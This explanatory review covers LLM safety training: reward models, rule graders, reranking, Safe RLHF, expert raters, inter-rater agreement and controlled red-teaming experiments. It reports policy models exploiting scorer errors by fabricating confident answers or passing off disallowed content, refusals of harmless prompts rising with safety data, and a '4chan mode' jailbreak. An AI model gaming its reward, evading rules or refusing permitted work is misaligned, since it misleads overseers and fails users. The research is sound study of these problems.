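For GPT-4, OpenAI had to handle conflicts between its ordinary reward model and the rubric grader. Suppose the reward model scores a hedging reply 1.5 points above the refusal OpenAI wants, while the grader gives the refusal 1 point and the hedging reply 0. The refusal gets the higher combined score only if OpenAI multiplies the grader's score by more than 1.5. OpenAI says it computed the best weights for overcoming such unwanted preferences, but it does not give the weights or the calculation. It also rewrote some of the conflicting data used to train the reward model, which removes part of the disagreement.

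Even a good reward can only reinforce responses that the policy model produces. OpenAI therefore added artificial examples of the desired refusal style to the supervised training before reinforcement learning. The policy model then produced such refusals often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

### Choosing among finished responses

A scorer can also improve a model's answers without changing the model. Before replying to a user, Sparrow can write eight candidate responses, four of them using web searches, and show only the one with the highest combined score. DeepMind calls this reranking and used it alongside reinforcement learning. Reranking takes extra computation for every reply, whereas reinforcement learning takes it only during training.

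Reranking combines the scores by multiplying them:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^M) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the candidate's preference score, and M is the average preference score on a set of test examples. The first part of the formula converts P into a number between 0 and 1, where an average candidate gets 0.5. Each R is the probability that the candidate follows a particular rule, and n is the number of rules. The second part is the geometric mean of these probabilities. A single low probability lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

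In this example, the average preference score is 1 and there are only two rules. Candidate A has a preference score of 2 and rule scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Candidate B has a preference score of 1 and rule scores of 0.95 and 0.95.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference part | e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 | e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.50 |
| Rule part | √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52 | √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.95 |
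| Combined score | about 0.38 | about 0.48 |

People would probably prefer A, but B wins because A is likely to break a rule.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of rules. Suppose there are 23, as in Sparrow's training, and A scores 0.95 on all of them except one, where it scores 0.3. The geometric mean is about 0.90, so A's combined score rises to 0.66 and A beats B. Even if the rule model gave a 99% probability that A broke that rule, A would score about 0.57 and still win. Each rule has only a twenty-third of the influence, so a response that obeys many rules can score well despite breaking one. Multiplying the 23 probabilities without taking the root would let B win in both cases. A developer who cares most about rare, serious violations might prefer that method, or might use the lowest rule score alone.

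Meta also chose the best responses from batches, but used them for training. In a method called rejection sampling, the largest Llama 2-Chat model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model selected the best one. Meta then trained both that model and the smaller ones to imitate the selected answers. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat used only rejection sampling, and Meta later added PPO.

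### A weight that adjusts during training

Weights and thresholds are difficult to choose in advance, and a good choice for an unsafe model may be too strict once the model has improved. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lets the weight change during training.

The crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violations. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they never had to decide which mattered more. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

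The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Rankings determine only the differences between scores. The safety marks determine where zero falls on the scale, because training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. For a response marked unsafe, the penalty from that mark is 0.13 if the model gives it a cost of 2, and 2.13 if the model gives it a cost of −2.

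Reinforcement learning then seeks the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a set limit. To do this it uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which works like a price on harm. Leaving out some technical terms, each response earns:

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

Suppose an unsafe response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe response has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. When λ is 0.25, the unsafe response scores 2.0 and the safe one 1.2, so training favours the unsafe response. When λ is 1, they score 0.5 and 1.5, so training favours the safe one.

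The algorithm updates λ as it goes:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

α controls how fast λ adjusts. With α at 0.04, λ at 1 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. It keeps rising until the policy model is safe enough, then falls, which gives helpfulness more weight.

The limit applies only to the average cost across responses. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every response, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The average can meet the limit despite the rare failures that adversarial training is meant to remove. If 99 responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −3.86, which satisfies even the strictest limit they used, −3.

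The researchers applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. The first round mainly used prompts from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. They also tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after three rounds. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. In the human comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgements gave gains of 245 and 268 points.

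A model that refused everything could hardly have gained so much in helpfulness. Still, Alpaca-7B was easy to improve on, since it gave harmful responses to about half the prompts. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-team phase, so some of the test attacks came from the same people as the training attacks. Because the later rounds added new prompts and ratings and tightened the limit at the same time, the overall result doesn't show how much the red-team prompts contributed.

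Dai and colleagues tested more directly whether to separate the two goals. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time when judging helpfulness alone and 66.53% when judging safety alone, but 61.65% when giving one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. These results support asking raters narrower questions, as DeepMind did with its rules.

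To test the adjustable weight, the researchers kept both scorers but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight. Replacing the cost model with a classifier of safe and unsafe responses, closer to Sparrow's rule model, also improved harmlessness much less. One possible reason is that a classifier learns whether a response is safe, but not which of two unsafe responses is worse.

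GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which all used one small model, so they suggest that separate scorers can help but are weaker evidence that such scorers always will.

### When the policy model exploits a scorer

Bai and colleagues give an example of a scoring mistake that a policy model could exploit. Of two responses to a question about how American presidential elections work, one admitted not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference model strongly favoured the wrong explanation. A policy model trained on the preference model's scores could learn to make up confident answers.

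To measure the problem, they split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained a policy model against one preference model and used the other only to check its progress. The two preference models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy model was exploiting errors specific to that preference model. Larger preference models were less vulnerable to this than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, since both preference models learned from the same group of crowdworkers and may share mistakes that the test would miss. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of the policy model directly, their preferences did not match the preference models' predictions.

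Meta looked for the same divergence by checking Llama 2-Chat with an additional, more general reward model trained on public data. It found none, and suggested that regular updates to its own reward models may have helped. Updating can become harder as the policy model improves, because its responses can be harder to judge. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The new red-team prompts may have produced more borderline cases.

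Adding a safety scorer therefore gives a developer more control, but it also adds errors that the policy model can learn to exploit. With a rule model, the policy model might learn wording that violates the intent of a rule but is still scored as compliant. With a rubric grader, it might learn to present disallowed content as neutral description. The penalty for straying from the original model slows this drift, but it also limits useful changes and doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

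## What domain experts add as raters, and how far raters agree

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic did not know whether their crowdworkers could judge answers about bombs or drugs. They had tried asking the workers how actionable the responses were, meaning how easily someone could use them, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and did not report them. The workers' lack of expertise may be one reason, though nobody tested this.

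### Which judgements need an expert

Most people can tell whether a response insults someone, refuses a request or mentions a helpline, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a chemical synthesis would work. Judging whether the response would help an attacker is harder still, because that also depends on what the attacker could easily find elsewhere. A chemist might see little danger in a correct response that repeats a textbook, but a lot in an incomplete one that explains the step where amateurs usually fail.

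Clinical soundness also involves more than accuracy. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compares a Chinese medical language model with junior doctors on 30 written cases, each containing a medication hazard such as a dose unsuited to the patient's kidneys. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated the answers. The junior doctors' answers received a median of 5 out of 5 for medical correctness but 4 for medication safety. A crowdworker who checked the facts in those answers would probably not notice the weaknesses in medication safety that the panel found.

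Experts can sometimes write criteria that let other people make a specialist judgement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for judging responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. The researchers plan to use domain experts as raters in future, which suggests that these raters were not experts. If so, laypeople can apply clinicians' criteria consistently, but it is unclear whether they would reach the same verdicts as clinicians.

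A direct test of what experts add would have experts and laypeople rate the same responses. The experts might not settle the laypeople's disagreements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which experts often failed to resolve disagreements among crowdworkers and introduced new ones based on their professional perspectives.

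### What experts did in the public cases

Developers often say they worked with experts, but what those experts do varies widely. For GPT-4, experts mainly wrote adversarial prompts and reported what they found. OpenAI said this let it test high-risk areas where judging the answers takes expertise.

Other experts advise on how a model should behave. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries and setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. Anthropic's in-house experts help decide how its model Claude should act in sensitive conversations. The company also receives guidance through the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. According to Anthropic,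 the rewards in Claude's training generally come from preferences collected from "real people" and from data based on the company's own thinking about Claude's character. Anthropic does not say whether any of those people were clinicians.

The more than 170 clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's October 2025 update had several roles. They were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and each did at least one of the following:

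- write ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- produce clinical analyses of the model's responses
- rate the safety of responses from different models
- give general guidance on OpenAI's approach

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI does not say whether it used the ideal responses as training examples or any of the ratings to train a reward model.

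OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which it describes as measurement tools. The same rubrics could supply rewards in training, but the announcement does not mention that use.

The clearest sign that expert judgements influence the reward is an early 2026 interview with Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Universal Medical Intelligence*. Singhal described physicians who compare and red-team the model's outputs. A smaller group of close advisers helps turn the physicians' views into tests and training data. Singhal spoke of having "physician signal be part of the training signal" and of using reinforcement learning to learn from experts' combined opinions,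 but did not say whether the physicians' comparisons train a reward model directly or are first turned into rubrics.

OpenAI's published account of GPT-5's safety training, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), describes one reward model that scores how well a response follows a written policy and another that scores how helpful it is. Its description of the reward mentions no expert raters, although experts could still influence the reward by helping to write the policy.

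SafeMed-R1 is an unusually detailed example of expert review. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed exam questions with worked reasoning. They scored the reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of five qualities and corrected it where necessary. At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that were kept. Ding and colleagues used this kind of material for supervised training. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 10,000 red-team queries, with a reward model that scored responses against medical-ethics criteria. Their main text does not make clear whether the physicians' scores trained that reward model.

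Those scores would have been a weak basis for a reward model. If the 160 physicians shared the approvals equally, each gave nearly 3,900, or about 65 every day. The scores also varied very little. Among items with complete records, 96.4% received the top score for clinical value and 94.2% received the middle score for the structure of the reasoning. A reward model learns from differences between responses, so it could learn little from these scores.

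As models improve, rating may become a better use of experts' time than writing. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and access to the internet but not AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that criticising an answer seems easier than producing a good one. But physicians have to judge models that outperform them in some narrow respects, which Singhal considers an open research problem.

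### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often independent raters reach the same judgement of the same response. The simplest measure, raw agreement, can be misleading because raters would sometimes agree by chance. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

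The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, and OpenAI describes their reliability as fair. How far the midpoint, 74%, exceeds chance depends on how often the clinicians call responses bad. If two clinicians each call half of the responses bad, they agree by chance 50% of the time (0.5² + 0.5²), and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If they each call only a fifth bad, chance agreement is 68% (0.2² + 0.8²), and kappa drops to 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19.

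| | Half of responses bad | A fifth of responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Chance that a second clinician confirms a "bad" verdict | 74% | 35% |

In the last row, each clinician calls 20% of responses bad and the two disagree on 26%. Half of those disagreements, or 13% of all responses, are ones that only the first clinician calls bad, which leaves 7% that both call bad. The second clinician therefore confirms only 7 of every 20 "bad" verdicts from the first, even though they agree on 74% of responses. This matters for safety training because bad responses should become rarer as a model improves, so the labels can become less reliable even if raw agreement stays the same. OpenAI does not report what share of responses its clinicians called bad, so its range can't be converted into kappa.

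Three reviewers judged how successful each of 1,000 attacks in Anthropic's red-team data had been, using the same five-point scale as the attacker. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 among the reviewers and the attacker. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Part of the first increase comes from the coarser scale, because on the five-point scale a 3 against a 4 counts as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4.

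The crowdworkers' yes-or-no agreement figure of 0.49 is close to the clinicians' 0.48 in the more favourable example above. This doesn't show that crowdworkers rate as well as clinicians, because the two groups judged different things and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

### Where physicians disagree

The largest public record of physicians judging a model's answers comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health conversations. More than 250 physicians helped write its roughly 49,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a response met one of 34 criteria. These covered 29,511 cases, 94% of which had two raters, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time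 by chance. Treating every case as having two raters gives a kappa of about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's figure of 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which must come from a different calculation.

Physicians disagreed far more when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
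| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on how to respond when the medical knowledge was uncertain, but not when they had to guess at details about the patient. This is a problem for rating responses to adversarial prompts, because the people who write these prompts often hide or invent context on purpose.

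Even so, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians account for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Judging cases within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, though this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but how much can't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice.

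Psychiatrists using more detailed scales agreed much less. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training, then had them score 360 responses from four models to invented mental health prompts on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between responses. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists differed most over responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Individual ratings of these responses were an average of 0.60 points from the group's mean, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

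The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both seem to have understood the scale but wanted different behaviour from the model.

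The study had only three raters, so it shows that experts can disagree this badly but doesn't establish that they usually do. An ICC also falls when the responses are of similar quality, or when one rater gives nearly all of them the same score. The interviews explain the pattern in the scores, so they are stronger evidence than the ICC that the psychiatrists had different standards.

### What disagreement does to a reward model

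Random mistakes by raters mostly shrink the differences between reward scores. If every response has a correct verdict and each clinician makes independent mistakes, 74% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.74. If careful raters would choose the safer of two responses 95% of the time, the two scores should differ by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, under the Bradley-Terry model. But if mistakes reverse 15% of the choices, the safer response wins only 81.5% of the time, and the difference shrinks to about 1.5.

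The reward model still scores the safer response higher, but by only half as much, so a high helpfulness score can more easily outweigh the safety score. For closely matched responses, the developer also needs about twice as many comparisons to measure the difference as well. The damage may be greater in practice, because Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise severely degraded reward models.

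When a small group of raters consistently disagrees, reinforcement learning can turn the preference of a narrow majority into the model's standard behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer responses that remind users they are talking to an AI, the reward model will score such responses slightly higher, by about 0.4, and training can then push the policy model to include the reminder almost every time. Averaging scores can also misrepresent raters, since the average of a strict and a lenient psychiatrist's ratings may reflect neither one's judgement.

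Differences in strictness matter less when raters compare responses. A strict psychiatrist and a lenient one may give the same two responses very different scores but still choose the same one as better. The ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts such differences as disagreement, so it probably overstates the problem for a reward model trained on comparisons. The ICC is more relevant to models trained on verdicts about individual responses, such as DeepMind's rule model. Comparisons do not help when experts value different things, as the psychiatrists did.

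Mistakes that raters share are the hardest to detect. If every crowdworker prefers a fluent answer with the wrong drug dose, agreement is perfect and the reward model learns to reward the wrong dose. Hiring more crowdworkers would only repeat the mistake. Experts have a clear advantage in catching such errors, but agreement statistics can't measure it.

### Rubrics, more raters and adjudication

A rubric helps more when raters have understood the question differently than when they disagree about the answer. In HealthBench, differences between the criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed despite having detailed descriptions of every score. A more concrete criterion, such as whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI, would probably have produced near-perfect agreement, but someone would first have to decide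 whether the reminder is desirable. With a rubric, the people who write it make that decision instead of the raters, which at least makes the decision easier to see and challenge.

Adding raters reduces random mistakes. If each clinician is independently wrong 15% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. In the psychiatrists' study, averaging three ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call excellent, would take about eight psychiatrists per response. That would be expensive for thousands of responses. Most HealthBench cases had only two raters, so when they disagreed there was no majority to settle it.

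In adjudication, a panel examines disputed or difficult cases. For SafeMed-R1, the researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each exam question up to five times. If it failed every time, as it did for 6.4% of items, at least two licensed clinicians reviewed the item independently. The researchers removed or rewrote items on which the reviewers could not agree. This suits exam questions, which should have a correct answer. With adversarial prompts, removing disputed cases would make the labels more consistent but also discard borderline cases that the policy model needs to learn to handle.

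Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreements. They argue that lengthy discussion can make experts conform, or make one abandon a defensible clinical view. They suggest that experts describe their approach before rating, and that developers keep the ratings for each approach separate. Strong disagreement could then prompt more cautious behaviour or human review. Separate ratings preserve information that averaging would lose, but the developer still has to decide which approach the policy model should follow with a given user.

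## Controlled comparisons of models with and without adversarial training

Noisy ratings may still be good enough to make a model safer. The most direct test of this is to train several versions of the same base model, varying one part of the training, and compare them. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta published such experiments in 2022 and 2023. Newer experiments use smaller models but vary factors the older ones held fixed, including who rated the responses.

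### Anthropic's four kinds of chatbot

Ganguli and colleagues started with language models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and turned each into four chatbots:

- The *plain* chatbot saw one example conversation, which showed it the format.
- The *prompted* chatbot saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- The *rejection-sampling* chatbot wrote 16 responses as the prompted chatbot would, and a preference model picked the two least harmful.
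- The *reinforcement-trained* chatbot began as the prompted one, and Anthropic then trained it to earn high scores from the preference model.

The preference model had learned from attacks on the largest prompted chatbot, so only the last two chatbots benefited from red-team data. Crowdworkers attacked each of the twelve chatbots at least 1,151 times.

The researchers measured success by the attackers' ratings and by the preference model, which scored every response in the conversation for harmlessness. Only the worst of these scores counted.

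| Chatbot | Attackers' ratings | Preference model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About as easy to attack as the prompted one | No trend with size |
| Prompted | About as easy to attack as the plain one | No trend with size |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, though level with reinforcement training at 52 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement training | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size increases |

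Rejection sampling did well on both measures, which is decent evidence that a preference model trained on red-team data can filter out harmful responses. But the main result, that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning become harder to attack as they get larger, appears only in the preference model's scores.

Those scores favour any chatbot that Anthropic optimised to score well on them. Suppose that responses to an attack vary in true harmlessness with a standard deviation of 1, and that the preference model's errors vary by the same amount. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will then score about 2.5 points above a typical response, on average, but it will be only about 1.25 points more harmless. The rest is error in its favour. Reinforcement learning can inflate scores further, because it tries many more responses and keeps adjusting the chatbot towards those that score well. Ganguli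 and colleagues acknowledge that they expected these chatbots to score well "by design".

The trend with size could still be partly real. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were harder to exploit, and each chatbot in this experiment learned from a preference model of its own size. This also means the 52-billion-parameter chatbot had both a better preference model and more capacity, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

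The attackers' ratings have weaknesses too. Reviewers often disagreed with them, and an attacker who has seen only refusals may rate a mildly rude reply as a success. This noise could hide a modest trend. Another possible explanation is that the score reflects only the worst response while the attacker judges the whole conversation. This seems less likely, because averaging the scores within each conversation made no significant difference.

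Rejection sampling's success is also hard to interpret, because Ganguli and colleagues thought it came partly from evasive responses. They did not measure helpfulness in these conversations, so the size of that effect is unknown. None of the chatbots became reliably safe. With either method, they still occasionally gave very harmful responses, and Anthropic staff could get the reinforcement-trained chatbot to produce offensive text by asking it to enter "4chan mode", named after the abusive web forum.

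Surprisingly, the 14 examples in the chatbot's prompt had no measurable effect against people who could adapt their attacks, although the same examples had made models noticeably less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts. A safety measure that does well on a fixed test can therefore still fail against a live attacker.

The comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning but without red-team data, so one can't tell how much of the result came from that data and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

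### Sparrow with and without red-team data

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind trained several copies of Chinchilla with reinforcement learning. The copies differed in whether the reward included the rule model as well as the preference models, and in whether the training conversations included adversarial ones. The adversarial conversations came from both crowdworkers and Chinchilla itself. None of the copies could search the web or choose among several finished responses, so neither ability could affect the comparison.

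People then tried to make each model break a particular rule. Raters also compared each model's responses with those of a baseline, Chinchilla with a prompt but no further training.

| Reward | Without red-team conversations | With red-team conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | Much preferred to the baseline, but breaks more rules | Fewer violations |
| Preference and rules | Fewer violations | Fewest violations, and still clearly preferred to the baseline |

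The top row is the closest these older experiments come to a clean test of adversarial prompts. It compares models that had the same starting point and reward but were trained on different conversations. The model trained on red-team conversations broke fewer rules, as judged by people rather than by a reward model that the training had optimised against.

The red-team conversations helped even without a reward for following rules, probably because they drew out abusive or absurd replies that reinforcement learning could then correct. Most raters presumably dislike such replies, so the preference models already gave them low scores, but a model trained only on ordinary questions rarely writes them.

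The bottom row probably understates how much red-teaming helped. The rule model was trained mostly on conversations in which people tried to make a model break a rule, so even the bottom-left model's improvement came partly from red-teaming.

The result shows resistance only to familiar kinds of attack, because the people who tested the models were attacking the same rules that DeepMind had trained on. DeepMind's charts also generally show 68% intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals and make small differences look more certain than they are. The training that made people like the responses most also produced more rule violations, so a developer can't maximise both how much people like the responses and how well the model follows the rules.

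The final version of Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with supervised training, web search and selection from eight candidate responses. It broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. Because it differs from the baseline in so many ways, that figure is weak evidence of how much any single component contributed.

### Why five of Sparrow's rules did not improve

DeepMind tested Sparrow on 18 rules. Training reduced violations of most of them, but not of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind attributed these exceptions to scarce data, web pages that seemed to support bad answers, and preference raters who had never seen the rules.

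The first explanation fits the numbers poorly. This table lists the five failures and three other rules for comparison. The number of violations is the number of ratings multiplied by the share that recorded a violation.

| Rule against | Ratings | Share recording a violation | Approximate violations | One of the five failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 222 | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | 82 | Yes |
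| Insults | 562 | 14% | 79 | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | 76 | Yes |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | 52 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | 734 | 13% | 95 | No |
| Threats | 517 | 9% | 47 | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | 37 | No |

The rule model's training data contained about six times as many violations of the medical rule as of the rule on sexual aggression, yet of the two, only the medical rule is among the failures.

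Sparrow's prompts support the web-search explanation in the case of medical advice. The prompt for answering without a search includes an example in which Sparrow declines a medical question and recommends a doctor, while the prompt for answering with a search does not. Sparrow may therefore have had a good example to imitate only when it did not search. The copies of Chinchilla that couldn't search would have been a good test of this, but DeepMind reported only their overall violation rates.

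The other failures may have different causes. Raters often disagreed about microaggressions, so the rule model learned from unreliable labels. Legal advice had the lowest violation rate of any rule in the training data, which left less room for improvement and made any improvement harder to detect.

A model can avoid every offensive generalisation and still favour stereotypes in its answers overall. Red-teamers who look for a single bad response can't be expected to catch this pattern. DeepMind measured it on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model's answers favour stereotypes as often as they contradict them. After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of which person a pronoun refers to. It also rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on deliberately ambiguous questions from another test, BBQ, partly because the trained model was less willing to answer "I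 don't know".

### Llama 2 with different amounts of safety data

Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in its reinforcement learning and one without. They ran both on Meta's safety and helpfulness test prompts and scored the answers with the company's two reward models. The version trained with adversarial prompts had higher safety scores overall, with fewer answers near zero, and about the same helpfulness scores.

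It is unclear how closely the two versions matched in other respects. To illustrate the effect, Meta shows an early version of the model writing a scam email and a later one refusing. But the early version had received only supervised training, while the later one came from the fifth round of RLHF, so the refusal could have many causes.

Meta's other experiment has a better design. The researchers trained six versions of Llama 2 from the same pretrained model, each on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Even in the version with the most safety data, safety examples made up only about a tenth of the total.

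As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The decline in the worst responses is more important, because an average can improve without any change in rare, serious failures. A steady trend as data increases is also more convincing than a single before-and-after difference, because chance variation between training runs would be unlikely to produce it.

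The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which Meta attributes to the large amount of helpfulness data. But when the researchers counted refusals of harmless prompts directly, they found that these became more common as they added safety data, although they remained rare on ordinary requests.

Both experiments rely on Meta's own reward models, which have the same kind of weakness as Anthropic's preference model. Meta's safety model would probably detect a large improvement, but it failed to flag many unsafe responses, so some responses that moved out of the lowest scores may still have been dangerous. Meta describes the second experiment as a study of its RLHF data, but it trained the six versions with its supervised method, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of safety data than about training against a reward model.

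Meta also found that putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt raised the safety score. Prompting had worked poorly against Anthropic's crowdworkers, so a test with live attackers would have been useful.

### Fresh attacks and the model's own responses

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of safety data on four small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by training them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. They then trained one copy of each model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a fixed public dataset of about 70,000 examples with human labels. They trained another copy in an automated loop in which models wrote new attacks, the copy answered them, and two other models scored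 the answers for safety and helpfulness.

Both copies were trained with a form of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses and no separate reward model. The loop needed between one-eleventh and one-sixth as much data as the public set.

| Test | Safety of the loop-trained models, relative to the public-data models | Helpfulness, relative to the public-data models |
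|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 17.1% better | 6.75% worse |
| SALAD-Bench, a large safety test | 12.3% better | 7.5% better |
| Human ratings from 1 to 5 | 7.94% better | 2.67% better |

The first two rows give changes in the scores of automated graders, not in violation rates. These graders were different from the ones that scored responses during training, an improvement on Anthropic's and Meta's designs. Human ratings of safety also improved, but by less than the automated scores.

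The loss of helpfulness on attack prompts is less worrying because a grader that scores only helpfulness will favour a model that complies with a harmful request, so a safer model should score lower. On harmless prompts, the two kinds of model were nearly equal in helpfulness, with the loop-trained ones ahead by 0.71%. Both were 4% to 5% less helpful than the models were before either kind of safety training.

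These results suggest that attacks aimed at a model's current weaknesses are more useful than a larger fixed collection. However, Saha and colleagues changed the prompts, the source of the ratings, and the source of the responses at the same time. In the loop, each model learned from its own responses, while the public data contained responses from other models.

The source of the responses may matter a good deal. *More is Less* (2025) found that in DPO safety training, models trained on their own responses became safer than those trained on responses from a mixture of models, even when the mixture included stronger ones such as GPT-4o. With mixed data, the preferred and rejected responses often differed so obviously that a simple classifier could separate them. A model can then learn a shortcut, such as imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes a response safe. This supports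 collecting new ratings of responses from the latest version of the policy model. It also means that some of the advantage Saha and colleagues found may not come from fresh attacks.

### Changing who rates the responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters and kept the prompts and responses fixed. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored model's responses to prompts about gender, some of which came from Anthropic's red-team data. They then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

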